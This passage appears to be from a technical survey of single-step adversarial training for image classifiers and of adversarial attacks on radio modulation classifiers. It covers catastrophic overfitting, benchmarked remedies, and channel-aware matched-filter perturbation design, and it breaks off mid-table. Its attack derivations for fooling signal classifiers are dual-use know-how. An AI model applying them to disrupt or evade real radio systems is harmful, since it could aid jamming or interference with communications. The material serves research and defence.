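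Adversarial training made the single-step attack itself weaker. Single-step perturbations from an ordinary Inception v3 gave an undefended Inception v4 an error rate of 39.2%, but those from the adversarially trained version gave only 31.1%. This comparison tested whether the network had merely memorised the training attack, in which case its perturbations should still have harmed other networks as much as before.

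Their remedy, ensemble adversarial training, adds perturbations computed on other networks whose weights stay fixed. The network being trained cannot weaken those perturbations by changing the shape of its own loss. One of their networks won the first round of a 2017 competition on defences, in which competitors attacked it without access to its weights. The method mainly protects against such black-box attacks. For white-box robustness, most researchers turned to training on PGD, which multiplies the computation because every update needs several gradients.

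### The return of the single step

In 2020 Eric Wong, Leslie Rice and Zico Kolter showed that single-step training could produce networks robust to PGD after all. According to Zhao and Bagchi (2025), in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, their recipe changes the attack slightly. It first moves each pixel by a random amount between −ε and ε, then computes the gradient at that point, takes a sign step of 1.25ε, and clips the total perturbation back to ε. The attack no longer computes an image's gradient at the same point each time, so the network benefits less from bending the loss around that point.

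Wong, Rice and Kolter also identified the failure now called catastrophic overfitting. Partway through training, robustness to PGD suddenly collapses, while accuracy under the single-step attack stays high or rises. Random starts make the collapse less likely at moderate budgets but do not rule it out. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a network with random starts on CIFAR-10 at ε = 16/255. Its robustness collapsed in all three runs, and it finished with 0% accuracy under PGD.

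### A collapse within 100 batches

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained ResNet-18, a common image network, on CIFAR-10 with the plain sign method at ε = 8/255. In three runs the collapse came between epochs 19 and 21, where an epoch is one pass through the training set. Accuracy under ten steps of PGD (PGD-10) dropped from 45% to 0.5%. Measuring it once per epoch gave no consistent warning, so Pan also saved the weights every 100 batches, about four times per epoch.

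| | Last healthy checkpoint | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD-10 | 44% | 11% |
| Accuracy on clean images | 73% | 80% |
| Cosine between single-step and PGD directions | 0.82 | 0.00 |

A cosine of zero means the single step has become perpendicular to the direction PGD finds. The training attack is then nearly harmless, so the network is in effect training on clean images, and its clean accuracy rises. Someone who watched only clean accuracy and accuracy under the training attack would think training was going well.

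Weak iterative attacks don't reveal the collapse either. After the collapse, accuracy under three PGD steps of 2/255 rose to 86%, although PGD-10 defeated the network. More frequent checkpoints did show a warning sign, as the cosine fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before robustness dropped.

During the collapse, images become vulnerable at different times. About 16% of the images that were robust beforehand became vulnerable at least 100 batches before the median image. The first to fail tended to be those whose correct class had a logit only slightly above the next-highest. Images became vulnerable in a similar order in a second, independently trained network (rank correlation 0.48), so the order depends partly on the images.

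### Why the loss stops being linear

The most direct explanation is that the loss near each image stops being close to linear, so one gradient no longer indicates where the loss is high. Single-step training can miss this because it evaluates the loss only at the end of the full step. For example, if the loss is 2δ − 5δ² and ε = 0.4, the full step gives 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, so the attack appears to do no damage. Half that step would have raised the loss by 0.2.

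Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, found this pattern in real networks. They attacked a network that had collapsed while training at ε = 8/255, using sign steps of other lengths. Its accuracy was high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255, so a smaller perturbation did more harm. They call this epsilon overfitting, and it is a more severe form of what Kurakin and colleagues had noticed when they trained with a fixed ε.

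The same team turned the loss of linearity into a cheap alarm. They compare the input gradient before the step with the input gradient after it. If H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, a short step αv changes the gradient from g to about g + αHv. Only the part of Hv perpendicular to g can turn the gradient, and the cosine between the two gradients falls below 1 by roughly

½ α² ‖(Hv)⊥‖₂² / ‖g‖₂².

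Training already computes the first gradient for the attack, and the second needs only a small extension of the backpropagation that updates the weights. In one run on CIFAR-10, the cosine between the two gradients began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under the sign method visibly diverged from accuracy under PGD.

The attack fails because the loss is no longer locally linear, but this does not explain why training turns a nearly linear loss into a strongly curved one, or why the loss does not become nearly linear again.

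### Drifting weights or a learned trigger?

Pan looks for the answer in the weights. During training Pan kept a running average of them,

w̄ ← 0.9995 w̄ + 0.0005 w,

which mostly reflects the last 2,000 or so batches. While the current weights collapsed, the average kept its accuracy under PGD-10 at 44–46%. Pan then moved in a straight line from the average to the current weights and recomputed the attack at each point. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level all the way. On the lines that ended in collapsed weights, PGD-10 accuracy lost 69–77% of its value. Training therefore has almost no incentive to undo the change, since the robust and the collapsed weights look about equally good to it.

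This explains well why the network does not recover, but it explains less about what starts the drift. Pan assumes that the drift is random, with no preferred direction, when arguing that averaging cancels it. Pan concedes that this assumption fails for plain FGSM training, where a persistent bias eventually shifts the average too. The collapse Pan recorded occurred under plain FGSM training, so something must have been pushing those weights in a consistent direction.

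Zhao and colleagues suggest that catastrophic overfitting resembles a backdoor, a hidden pattern that someone plants in training data so that the network responds to the pattern instead of the content. They think single-step perturbations contain a faint pattern for each class, which the network learns to use as a trigger. This is similar to label leaking, and it would explain how a collapsed network can classify attacked images more accurately than clean ones. One of their collapsed networks, trained on CIFAR-100 (a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes), classified 47.4% of FGSM images and 39.4% of clean images correctly.

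To test the idea, they kept a running average of the perturbations for each class and added a term to the loss that discouraged new perturbations from resembling it. Random-start training at ε = 16/255 then stayed stable, and final accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack was 14.8% instead of zero. The result fits a learned trigger but does not prove it, because several penalties designed for other reasons also prevent collapse. Some of their measurements are harder to reconcile with a trigger. After the collapse, the perturbations for different classes overlapped almost completely, so the explanation requires the trigger to be only a small part of each perturbation.

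They also suggest that the trigger runs along a separate pathway through the network, formed mainly by weights that lie unusually far from their layer's average. Pan's results make a neatly separate pathway less likely. Restoring the 20% of weight arrays that had changed most raised accuracy under PGD-10 only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse. The two teams used different budgets and slightly different training, so this is not a direct refutation.

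The three explanations can all be partly right. A class pattern could lead the network to bend its loss, the bending would make the single step harmless, and the flat training loss would then leave the weights unchanged. Nobody has yet shown that these events happen in this order.

### What the remedies achieve

Until recently it was hard to compare remedies, because papers used different networks, training schedules and data. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, reimplemented more than twenty methods and trained each three times under the same conditions. The table shows some of their results at ε = 8/255, all for ResNet-18 trained for 100 epochs.

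| Training method | CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sign method | 37.3% | 16.6% | 1,996 s |
| Random start | 43.1% | 21.4% | 1,902 s |
| Larger noise (N-FGSM) | 47.8% | 24.9% | 1,941 s |
| Gradient alignment (GradAlign) | 48.0% | 25.4% | 5,612 s |
| Matching clean and attacked outputs (NuAT) | 50.1% | 14.4% | 2,937 s |
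| Removing label information (LIET) | 50.0% | 26.6% | 2,605 s |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.5% | 26.9% | 7,027 s |

The best single-step methods come within half a percentage point of PGD training with weight averaging, in little more than a third of the time. PGD training without averaging reached only 44.3% on CIFAR-10, but the averaged version is the fairer comparison because the single-step methods in the benchmark also use averaging.

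These figures understate how often training collapses. Pan and Yao score the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images, which usually comes from before any collapse, so even the plain sign method can score 37.3%. The spread between runs shows the collapses more clearly. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation was 5.3 percentage points with random starts and 25.3 for ELLE, a method that penalises departures from local linearity.

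Gradient alignment directly penalises the network for becoming less linear around each training image. The penalty is one minus the cosine between the gradient at the image and the gradient at a random point within the budget. Computing the extra gradients makes training take nearly three times as long as with the plain sign method, and the method can still fail. In tests by Zhao and colleagues at ε = 16/255, its accuracy under PGD ended at 0% in all three runs.

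N-FGSM draws its random noise from a range wider than ε and does not clip the result. It adds almost no computation and does well on the standard datasets. But on PathMNIST, a set of medical images, Teymourian and colleagues found that a network trained with N-FGSM had 1.9% accuracy under AutoAttack, and searching over the method's settings did not fix this.

### Using the curvature

Teymourian and colleagues' own method, SORA, chooses the length of the step from the curvature of the loss. Along the sign direction p = sign(g), the loss starts with slope ‖g‖₁. After a trial step of length α, its slope is p·g′, where g′ is the new gradient. If the loss is quadratic, the slope changes at a constant rate, so the peak lies at

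α* = α / (1 − p·g′/‖g‖₁).

In the quadratic example, the slope is 2 at the start and −2 after a step of 0.4. The formula gives 0.4/(1 + 1) = 0.2, exactly where the peak is. If the slope does not fall, the formula does not give a useful peak, so the method takes its longest permitted step.

SORA avoids extra computation by using a running average of the slope ratio from earlier batches, with a fixed constant in place of α. It draws a separate step for each pixel value, between zero and α*, so that the network cannot adapt to a single length. On PathMNIST, networks trained with it had 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack. Removing the curvature-based step cut accuracy under PGD-10 from 45.6% to 17.2%. On CIFAR-10 the method almost always chose its maximum step, so the adjustment matters mainly on harder datasets.

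You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, use second-order information differently. They keep the attack and change the loss that the weights minimise. If z is the vector of clean logits and z′ the vector under attack, the cross-entropy loss under attack is never more than

J(z) + (z′ − z)·∇J(z) + ¼‖z′ − z‖₂².

The last term penalises any large change in the logits, even one that does not raise the loss. You and Lee train on this bound at first and gradually shift to the ordinary adversarial loss. They report that adding the bound to existing fast methods improves robustness and makes the loss smoother. The bound holds only for the perturbation the attack finds, so it gives no guarantee about stronger perturbations that a single step misses.

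### Going back to the averaged weights

Pan's remedy relies on the fact that the averaged weights can remain robust after the current weights have collapsed. After each epoch, the training program checks accuracy under PGD-10 on held-out images. If accuracy has fallen more than 8 percentage points below its best value, the program replaces the current weights with their average. The drop never exceeded 6.5 points in healthy runs, and it was at least 9.6 points in the first bad epoch of every observed collapse. The reset can fail if it comes even one epoch late. In one run, a threshold of 8 points led to a final accuracy of 50.6% under AutoAttack, whereas a threshold of 10 triggered the reset one epoch later, when the average had already deteriorated, and the run ended at 7.9%.

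Pan combined the reset with a loss that penalises differences between clean and attacked logits. Two of four runs on CIFAR-10 collapsed without the reset, and none of four collapsed with it. The runs with the reset averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, practically the same as PGD training with averaged weights. But by Pan's own calculation, seeing no collapse in four runs is compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. One of the collapsed runs kept its high accuracy on the held-out images, so the check would not have caught that kind of failure.

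On CIFAR-100 the method reached 27.2%, slightly above PGD training, in about half the time. The reset never triggered there, so the result was due to the loss. Adding the reset to plain FGSM training made little difference, and that training ended at 38.3%, about the same as its earlier benchmark result.

### Starting from a robust network

All these remedies are for networks that start from random weights. Zhao and Bagchi instead took a Swin transformer, an image network that others had already trained to be robust, and adapted it to new datasets with the plain sign method. It did not collapse at ε = 4/255 or 8/255. Overfitting began at 12/255 when they adjusted all the weights, but training was stable even at 32/255 when they adjusted only the final layer. They suggest that restricting which weights can change keeps the network away from the solution in which the attack fails.

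Averaged over several datasets, single-step training gave robust accuracy 0.39 percentage points lower than PGD at ε = 4/255 and 1.39 points lower at 8/255, but took about a quarter of the time. On the dataset used to compare remedies, gradient alignment took 51% longer than the plain sign method and did not improve average robustness. Only the adaptation is faster, since someone must first train the robust network.

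## How is the method applied to radio signals?

Most attacks on neural networks that process radio signals target modulation classifiers. These identify a signal's modulation, which is the way the transmitter varies a radio wave's amplitude, phase or frequency to encode a message. Binary phase-shift keying (BPSK) switches the wave between two phases, and each choice, called a symbol, carries one bit. QPSK uses four phases and sends two bits per symbol. QAM16 varies both amplitude and phase to produce 16 symbols, which carry four bits each. Analogue schemes such as AM and FM vary the wave continuously.

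### From radio wave to network input

A receiver records the wave as a series of samples, each with two numbers. The in-phase component I measures how much of the wave is in step with a reference wave, and the quadrature component Q measures how much is in step with the same reference shifted by a quarter of a cycle. On a plot of I against Q, the distance from the origin is the amplitude and the angle is the phase, so the four QPSK symbols form the corners of a square. Engineers write the pair as one complex number, I + jQ, where j is the square root of −1.

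The samples that arrive differ from those the transmitter sent. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification*, model received sample number l as

x[l] = h[l] e^(−j2π(vlT + θ)) s[l] + z[l].

Here s[l] is the transmitted sample and h[l] is the channel gain, which can vary over time. The exponential rotates the sample to account for a frequency offset v and a phase offset θ, where T is the time between samples. The last term, z[l], is noise, which engineers usually model as independent draws from a normal distribution. The classifier takes I and Q as separate inputs, so 128 samples become 256 numbers.

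### Why a receiver would use a network

Two cooperating radios use a modulation agreed in advance, but any other receiver has to infer it. Lin, Zhao and colleagues describe several uses for this inference in *Threats of Adversarial Attacks in DNN-Based Modulation Recognition*. A cognitive radio, which adapts to the signals around it, can use the modulation to tell a band's primary users from its secondary users and to find unused frequencies. Regulators can use it to monitor stations, and armies can use it to gather information about enemy signals and choose how to jam them.

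*On the benefits of robust models in modulation recognition* (Maroto, Bovet and Frossard, 2021) compares neural networks with two older approaches to recognising a signal's modulation. Likelihood methods calculate how probable the received signal would be under each modulation. No classifier can beat an exact calculation with the right channel model, but the exact calculation is infeasible in practice, and real channels corrupt signals in ways the model omits. Feature methods compute statistics that an engineer has chosen and pass them to a simpler classifier. A network learns its own features from the raw samples and needs no explicit channel model.

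The attacker may be a jammer trying to disrupt a cognitive radio, or the transmitter itself, which perturbs its own signal so that an eavesdropper cannot identify the modulation.

### The usual test bed

Much of the research uses RML2016.10a, a public dataset of 220,000 simulated signals. It covers 11 modulations, eight digital and three analogue, at 20 noise levels, with 1,000 signals for each combination. Each signal has 128 complex samples. Researchers usually pair the dataset with VT-CNN2, a network with two convolutional layers, which slide small filters along the samples, followed by two fully connected layers.

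The dataset has known faults. Maroto and colleagues point out that its signals for one modulation, AM-SSB, contain only noise. They also consider 128 samples per signal too few for reliable statistics. At eight samples per symbol, a signal holds only 16 symbols, so a QAM64 signal can show at most a quarter of the modulation's 64 symbols. Noise is stronger than the signal at half of the noise levels. A variant of VT-CNN2 classified only 58.6% of the test signals correctly without any attack.

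A later dataset, RML2018.01a, has 24 modulations and more than 2.5 million signals of 1,024 samples each. *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* (Owfi, Bamdad and colleagues, 2025) describes its simulated channels as far more challenging.

### Power instead of visibility

The natural limit on a radio attack is the power of the perturbation. A perturbation to an image has to be hard for people to see, but people don't judge radio signals by eye, and noise distorts the waveform anyway. A fixed ε would also be a poor limit because received signals differ greatly in strength, so the same perturbation might be negligible beside a strong signal and overwhelm a weak one.

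*Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification* (Sadeghi and Larsson, 2018) therefore proposed measuring the perturbation's power relative to both the signal and the noise. Engineers express such power ratios in decibels (dB), ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio. A ratio of 1 is 0 dB, a ratio of 2 is about 3 dB, and every factor of 10 adds 10 dB. If the signal has a power of 1, the noise 0.1 and the perturbation 0.01, then the perturbation is at −20 dB relative to the signal and −10 dB relative to the noise.

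| Ratio | Meaning | Value | In decibels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNR | signal to noise | 1/0.1 = 10 | 10 dB |
| PSR | perturbation to signal | 0.01/1 = 0.01 | −20 dB |
| PNR | perturbation to noise | 0.01/0.1 = 0.1 | −10 dB |

Multiplying PSR by SNR cancels the signal power and leaves PNR, so in decibels the two add up: −20 + 10 = −10. (Some papers use the inverse of PSR, which only reverses the sign of its decibel value.)

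To run the fast gradient method, the attacker has to convert the ratio into a budget. Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformer with Adversarial Indicator Token against Adversarial Attacks*, do this for received samples x that already contain noise. The total power of x is the noise power times SNR + 1, so the noise accounts for about ‖x‖₂²/(SNR + 1) of its energy. The budget is PNR times that amount:

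P = PNR · ‖x‖₂² / (SNR + 1),

with both ratios as plain numbers. At an SNR of 10 dB and a PNR of 0 dB, P is one eleventh of ‖x‖₂², so the perturbation is 30% as long as the input.

Sadeghi and Larsson call a perturbation "(quasi) imperceptible" if its PNR is at most 0 dB, and many later papers use the same limit. It is generous by the standards of image attacks, since even the sign method's perturbations for GoogLeNet averaged less than 5% of the image's length. A perturbation with low power also may not look like noise. An ideal BPSK signal lies entirely in the I component, and *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications* (Flowers, Buehrer and Headley, 2019) shows one example in which the boxy outline of a sign perturbation is easy to see in Q.

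### Searching over classes and step lengths

Sadeghi and Larsson saw two weaknesses in the fast gradient method. It always uses the whole budget, even when a shorter step would do, and it follows a single gradient when another direction might reach a wrong class sooner. Their attack keeps the linearisation but adds a search:

1. For each class c, compute the gradient of J(x, c) with respect to the input and divide it by its ℓ2 norm. A step against this gradient is the targeted ℓ2 step for c.
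2. Find the shortest step in that direction that changes the label, by bisection. The search starts with the interval from 0 to the longest permitted step and tests the midpoint. If the label is still correct, the midpoint becomes the lower end of the interval; if not, it becomes the upper end. When the interval is narrow enough, record its upper end.
3. Choose the class with the smallest recorded length and use its step.

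Suppose the longest permitted step is 1 and the label changes at 0.3. The attacker tests 0.5, 0.25, 0.375, 0.3125 and so on, narrowing the interval to less than 0.01 after seven tests. With 11 classes, the attack takes 11 gradients and 77 further forward passes, compared with one gradient for the plain method. The attacker never computes a gradient at a perturbed point, so the choice of directions still relies entirely on the linear approximation at x.

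Bisection can miss the shortest successful step if the label changes more than once along the line. The attack also counts any wrong label as a success, even if it is not the class whose gradient set the direction.

Sadeghi and Larsson tested the attack on VT-CNN2 at three signal-to-noise ratios. Once the perturbation was about as strong as the noise, accuracy fell to zero at all three. Perturbations ten or more times weaker than the noise still reduced accuracy considerably.

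### What direct access assumes

The experiment makes three assumptions that favour the attacker. The attacker knows the network's weights, can align each sample of the perturbation with the corresponding sample of the signal, and knows the exact input. That input includes the receiver's own noise, which nobody can know before it occurs. Sadeghi and Larsson acknowledge these assumptions and relax them with universal perturbations.

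They describe the attacker as transmitting a signal, but their model adds δ to x at the receiver, so the perturbation does not pass through the simulated channel that the dataset's signals passed through. Flowers and colleagues object that this assumes the attacker has already compromised the eavesdropper's signal processing. They call such attacks "direct access" and consider them useful for finding a classifier's worst-case weaknesses, but less realistic than attacks over the air.

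An attacker could plausibly have direct access to the received signal in some cases. In *Vector Quantized Information Bottleneck Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks on Modulation Classifiers*, Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic (2026) point to Open-RAN, a mobile network design that combines components from several vendors. These components will exchange large amounts of received samples and may store them, so an attacker could alter the data after reception. The attacker can then know the noise, because the samples already contain it.

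Many researchers still assume direct access, but only as a simplification. *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Receivers with Unrolled LDPC Decoders* (2026) studies networks that recover the transmitted data itself. It sets the perturbation budget by PSR and injects the perturbation at the receiver's antennas. According to the paper, the results show a vulnerability of the receiver model, not an attack that someone could carry out over the air.

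### The sign method under a power limit

Flowers and colleagues tested direct access with the sign method, so they had to translate a power ratio into ε. The sign method shifts both I and Q by ε, which changes each complex sample by √2 ε and adds energy of 2ε². If a symbol lasts for k samples, the perturbation has energy 2kε² per symbol. They scale the signal to an energy of 1 per symbol, which makes this energy equal to the PSR, and therefore

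ε = √(PSR / 2k).

With eight samples per symbol and a PSR of −10 dB, ε is √(0.1/16), or about 0.079. I and Q values at this scale have a typical size of 0.25, so the attack changes each one by about a third of that.

For the same power, the ℓ2 step would increase the linearised loss more than the sign step does. If the gradient's components look like draws from a normal distribution, the sign step needs about 57% more power, or 2 dB, to match it. These experiments therefore somewhat understate what a single step can do under a power limit.

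On RML2016.10a, a PSR of −10 dB was enough to push accuracy below random guessing, which is 9% for 11 classes. An attack can push accuracy below chance because it steers the classifier away from the correct answer. Gaussian noise needed 8 dB more power, about 6.3 times as much, to reduce accuracy by the same amount. At a PSR of −30 dB, the sign method still reduced accuracy more than noise did.

Maroto and colleagues found a much larger advantage of 28 dB, a factor of about 630. They compared the powers needed for a partial loss of accuracy, whereas Flowers and colleagues compared the powers needed to reduce accuracy to the level of guessing. Maroto and colleagues used a sign perturbation with a PSR of −20 dB on the dataset's cleanest signals. Both results confirm that direction matters, as it does for images, but the size of the advantage remains very uncertain.

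Flowers and colleagues also followed individual signals as the perturbation grew. A BPSK signal kept its correct label until the PSR rose above about −15 dB, while a QAM16 signal lost it at about −30 dB. At the highest powers, the classifier again put the QAM16 signal in the QAM family and scored QAM64 only slightly above QAM16. Adding power had weakened the attack, which supports Sadeghi and Larsson's decision to search for the step length. The BPSK signal's wrong labels also came from related modulations, so some target classes are probably much harder for an attacker to reach than others, although all these results come from single examples.

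### Longer signals, better accuracy and more damage

A longer recording contains more symbols and should be easier to classify, but it also gives the attacker more numbers to change. Flowers and colleagues tested this trade-off on simulated signals with five modulations. They trained the same network design on inputs of 128, 256 and 512 samples. Accuracy rose with input length when there was no attack.

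Under the sign method, the 256-sample network replaced the 512-sample one as the most accurate at a PSR of only −55 dB, where ε is about 0.00044. Above −15 dB the ranking was completely reversed, so the network with the shortest input was the most accurate and the one with the longest input was the least.

This agrees with the argument that many small changes add up. At a fixed PSR, ε does not depend on length, so four times as many samples allow a perturbation with four times the energy. But the networks with longer inputs also have more weights, because the first fully connected layer grows with the input. This was not the case in the image experiments of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues.

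Maroto and colleagues give a rougher comparison across datasets. They trained a variant of VT-CNN2 on each and attacked it with 20 steps of PGD under an ℓ∞ limit.

| Dataset | Samples per signal | Clean accuracy | PSR −25 dB | PSR −20 dB | PSR −15 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RML2016.10a, 11 modulations | 128 | 58.6% | 44.4% | 32.5% | 16.8% |
| RML2018.01a, 24 modulations | 1,024 | 45.2% | 9.9% | 5.1% | 2.0% |
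| Their own, 16 digital modulations | 1,024 | 100% | 25.8% | 4.8% | 0.4% |

Accuracy fell far more on the datasets with longer signals, although these datasets also differ in their modulations and channels. The last row is the most worrying because the classifier was perfectly accurate on clean signals, yet a perturbation with a hundredth of the signal's power reduced its accuracy to below the 6.25% expected from guessing. These signals contain only mild noise, at an SNR of 20 dB.

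Radio signals also allow a test that photographs do not, because engineers know exactly how digital modulations differ. Each modulation has its own arrangement of symbols on the plot of I against Q. When Maroto and colleagues plotted the attacked signals, the perturbations had not moved the symbols towards those of the nearest other modulation. They conclude that the networks rely on accidental patterns in the training data instead of the statistics an ideal classifier would use. These patterns resemble the fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues found in images.

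### Newer classifiers

Classifiers have improved since VT-CNN2, but direct attacks still defeat them. In *Dual-Domain Constraints*, Wen, Ke and colleagues (2025) trained ResNet-18 to recognise 26 modulations from 1,024 samples and attacked signals with an SNR of 18 dB. At a PSR of −20 dB, the sign method changed the label of 91.9% of the signals the network had classified correctly, and ten steps of PGD changed 97.7%. The PNR was −2 dB, so the perturbation was slightly weaker than the noise. These rates apply when the perturbation reaches the classifier unchanged; even a simple receiver filter lowers them sharply.

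Transformers, which weigh the relevance of different parts of a signal to one another, are vulnerable too. Zhang and colleagues attacked them on RML2016.10a at an SNR of 10 dB, using the ℓ2 fast gradient method with the budget formula above. At a PNR of 0 dB, between 58% and 73% of the attacks succeeded against four comparison systems: an ordinary transformer and three systems with defences. The remaining signals were correctly classified or detected. PGD succeeded almost every time. Sadeghi and Larsson's search had fooled VT-CNN2 on every signal at the same power, though the classifiers differ.

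Zhang and colleagues' own transformer has an extra output trained to detect attacks. When the attacker took this detector into account, almost none of the single-step perturbations got past it, but 32% of the PGD ones did.

Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic found a similar gap between the sign method and PGD in 2026. Their undefended classifier recognised six types of signal with 100% accuracy, but PGD cut this to about 33% at ε = 0.1. They then placed an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds the signal, in front of the classifier. With this defence, accuracy at the same ε was 84% under the sign method and 54% under PGD.

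Adversarial training helps radio classifiers mainly against attacks like those used in training. In *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a residual network on PGD examples from RML2018.01a at an SNR of 10 dB. Its accuracy fell to 30.2% under five steps of DeepFool and 32.1% under Carlini and Wagner's attack. Putting a denoising network in front of the classifier raised these figures to 60.1% and 61.3%. But DeepFool stopped barely past the decision boundary in this experiment, so even a slight change to the signal could restore the correct label. With the denoiser in place, accuracy at ε = 0.1 was higher under AutoAttack (46.7%) than under PGD (42.3%). AutoAttack is normally the harder test, so this result suggests that the attacks did not take the denoiser into account.

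The sign method remains one of the standard attacks in work on radio signals. Owfi and colleagues used it and four other attacks against eleven network designs, then tested separate classifiers on the resulting signals. A classifier trained only on clean signals had an error rate of 79.6%, close to the 85.7% expected from guessing among seven modulations. Adversarial training reduced the error rate to 66.0%. Owfi and colleagues trained the classifiers on RML2016.10a and tested them on RML2018.01a, so part of the error comes from the change of dataset rather than the attacks.

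## What is the best perturbation when it must pass through a known channel?

An attacker who transmits over the air controls only the signal that leaves the antenna. The radio channel changes the amplitude and phase of each sample of the perturbation before it reaches the classifier. The best perturbation therefore depends on the channel as well as the gradient. If the attacker knows both, the linearised problem still has an exact solution.

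### The channel model

Kim considers a transmitter that sends a signal s, a receiver whose network classifies the modulation, and an attacker who transmits δ at the same time. The receiver gets

r = Hₜs + Hδ + n,

where Hₜ is the channel from the transmitter, H is the channel from the attacker, and n is noise. Without an attack, the classifier's input would be x = Hₜs + n, so the attacked input is x + Hδ. Sadeghi and Larsson's attack corresponds to H = I, the identity matrix, which leaves δ unchanged.

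H is diagonal, so each transmitted sample affects only one received sample. Sample i leaves the attacker as δᵢ and arrives as hᵢδᵢ, where hᵢ is a complex number. The magnitude of hᵢ scales the sample, and its angle rotates it in the I/Q plane. If hᵢ = 0.5j, for instance, a perturbation of 1 in the I component arrives as 0.5 in the Q component.

The power limit, ‖δ‖₂² ≤ P, applies at the attacker's antenna. Kim assumes at this stage that the attacker knows the network, the exact input x and the channel H, and that the perturbation arrives perfectly aligned with the signal.

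### Deriving the matched filter

Complex notation keeps the algebra short. Let gᵢ be the derivative of the loss with respect to Iᵢ, plus j times its derivative with respect to Qᵢ. If received sample i changes by uᵢ, the linearised loss changes by Re(gᵢ*uᵢ), where Re takes the real part and the star reverses the sign of the imaginary part. This is the ordinary dot product of the two (I, Q) pairs. Adding up all the samples, with u = Hδ, gives the linearised gain

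Re(gᴴHδ).

The superscript H stands for the conjugate transpose, which turns a column into a row (or transposes a matrix) and conjugates every entry. The attacker can group the channel with the gradient, because gᴴH = (Hᴴg)ᴴ. The problem then looks exactly like the one without a channel, with Hᴴg in place of g, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality settles it as before:

Re((Hᴴg)ᴴδ) ≤ ‖Hᴴg‖₂ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √P ‖Hᴴg‖₂.

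The gain reaches this bound only when δ points along Hᴴg and uses the whole budget. The best perturbation is therefore

δ = √P Hᴴg/‖Hᴴg‖₂, with gain √P ‖Hᴴg‖₂.

The gradient of the loss with respect to the transmitted signal is Hᴴg. *The Complex Gradient Operator and the CR-Calculus* (2009) states that a real-valued function of complex variables rises fastest along its complex gradient, so the attacker transmits along Hᴴg to raise the loss. For a targeted attack, the sign is reversed, as before.

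For a diagonal channel, each δᵢ is proportional to hᵢ*gᵢ. Multiplying by hᵢ* rotates the sample to cancel the channel's rotation, so the sample arrives with the phase that raises the loss. It also puts more power into samples that the channel carries well. Many programs store I and Q as separate real numbers, so hᵢ = a + jb becomes a 2-by-2 matrix with rows (a, −b) and (b, a). Transposing that matrix has the same effect as conjugating hᵢ.

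Radio engineers call the same idea matched filtering or maximum ratio transmission. *Optimal Multiuser Transmit Beamforming* (Björnson, Bengtsson and Ottersten, 2014) uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to show that it delivers the most power from an array of antennas to a single user. The user's receiver adds the antennas' signals into one number, just as the linearised loss adds the samples' effects in the attack.

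### A step that does not solve the problem

Kim linearises the loss in the same way but then says that setting

Hδ = αg

maximises it, where α scales the perturbation to fit the power limit. That would be right if the limit applied to the received perturbation Hδ. But the limit applies to δ, and making the received perturbation match the gradient requires δ = αH⁻¹g, which divides each component by its channel value. A sample that the channel weakens tenfold then needs ten times the amplitude and a hundred times the power.

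Kim's strongest attack does not use this step. It uses the matched-filter direction, so the mistake affects the explanation but not the attack. *Adversarial Sample Generation Method Based on Frequency Domain Transformation and Channel Awareness* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) copies the mistaken step, then also multiplies by the conjugate of the channel.

To see the size of the difference, suppose there are two real-valued samples, with g = (3, 4), P = 1 and h = (1, 0.1). The channel then passes the first sample unchanged and cuts the second to a tenth.

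| Design | Transmitted δ | Received Hδ | Linearised gain | Gain if h = (−1, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the channel | (0.60, 0.80) | (0.60, 0.08) | 2.12 | −1.48 |
| Invert the channel | (0.07, 1.00) | (0.07, 0.10) | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Matched filter | (0.99, 0.13) | (0.99, 0.01) | 3.03 | 3.03 |

Without a channel the gain would be 5. Inversion puts over 99% of its power into the second sample, which barely gets through, and does worse than ignoring the channel. But if the channel flips the sign of the first sample, ignoring the channel lowers the loss. The other two designs correct for the flip and keep their gains.

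### From inversion to the matched filter

Kim presents three designs. Channel inversion and the matched filter are two of them. The remaining one, the minimum mean squared error (MMSE) attack, starts from the perturbation d that the attacker would use if there were no channel. It looks for the transmission that arrives as close as possible to a multiple of d:

minimise ‖Hδ − γd‖₂² such that ‖δ‖₂² ≤ P.

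The factor γ sets how strong a perturbation the attacker would like the receiver to get. Adding a multiplier λ for the power limit and setting the derivative to zero gives, for each sample,

hᵢ*(hᵢδᵢ − γdᵢ) + λδᵢ = 0,

and therefore

δᵢ = γhᵢ*dᵢ / (|hᵢ|² + λ).

If λ is zero, this reduces to γdᵢ/hᵢ, which is channel inversion. If λ is much larger than every |hᵢ|², the denominator is nearly the same for all samples, and δ becomes proportional to hᵢ*dᵢ, the matched filter. For a given channel and dᵢ, the value of λ follows from γ and the power budget P. It stays at zero while γ is small enough for full inversion to fit within the budget. Beyond that point, λ must rise to keep the power at P.

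In the two-sample example, d = (0.6, 0.8), and the designs that use the full budget are as follows.

| γ | λ | Transmitted δ | Linearised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0 | (0.07, 1.00) | 0.62 |
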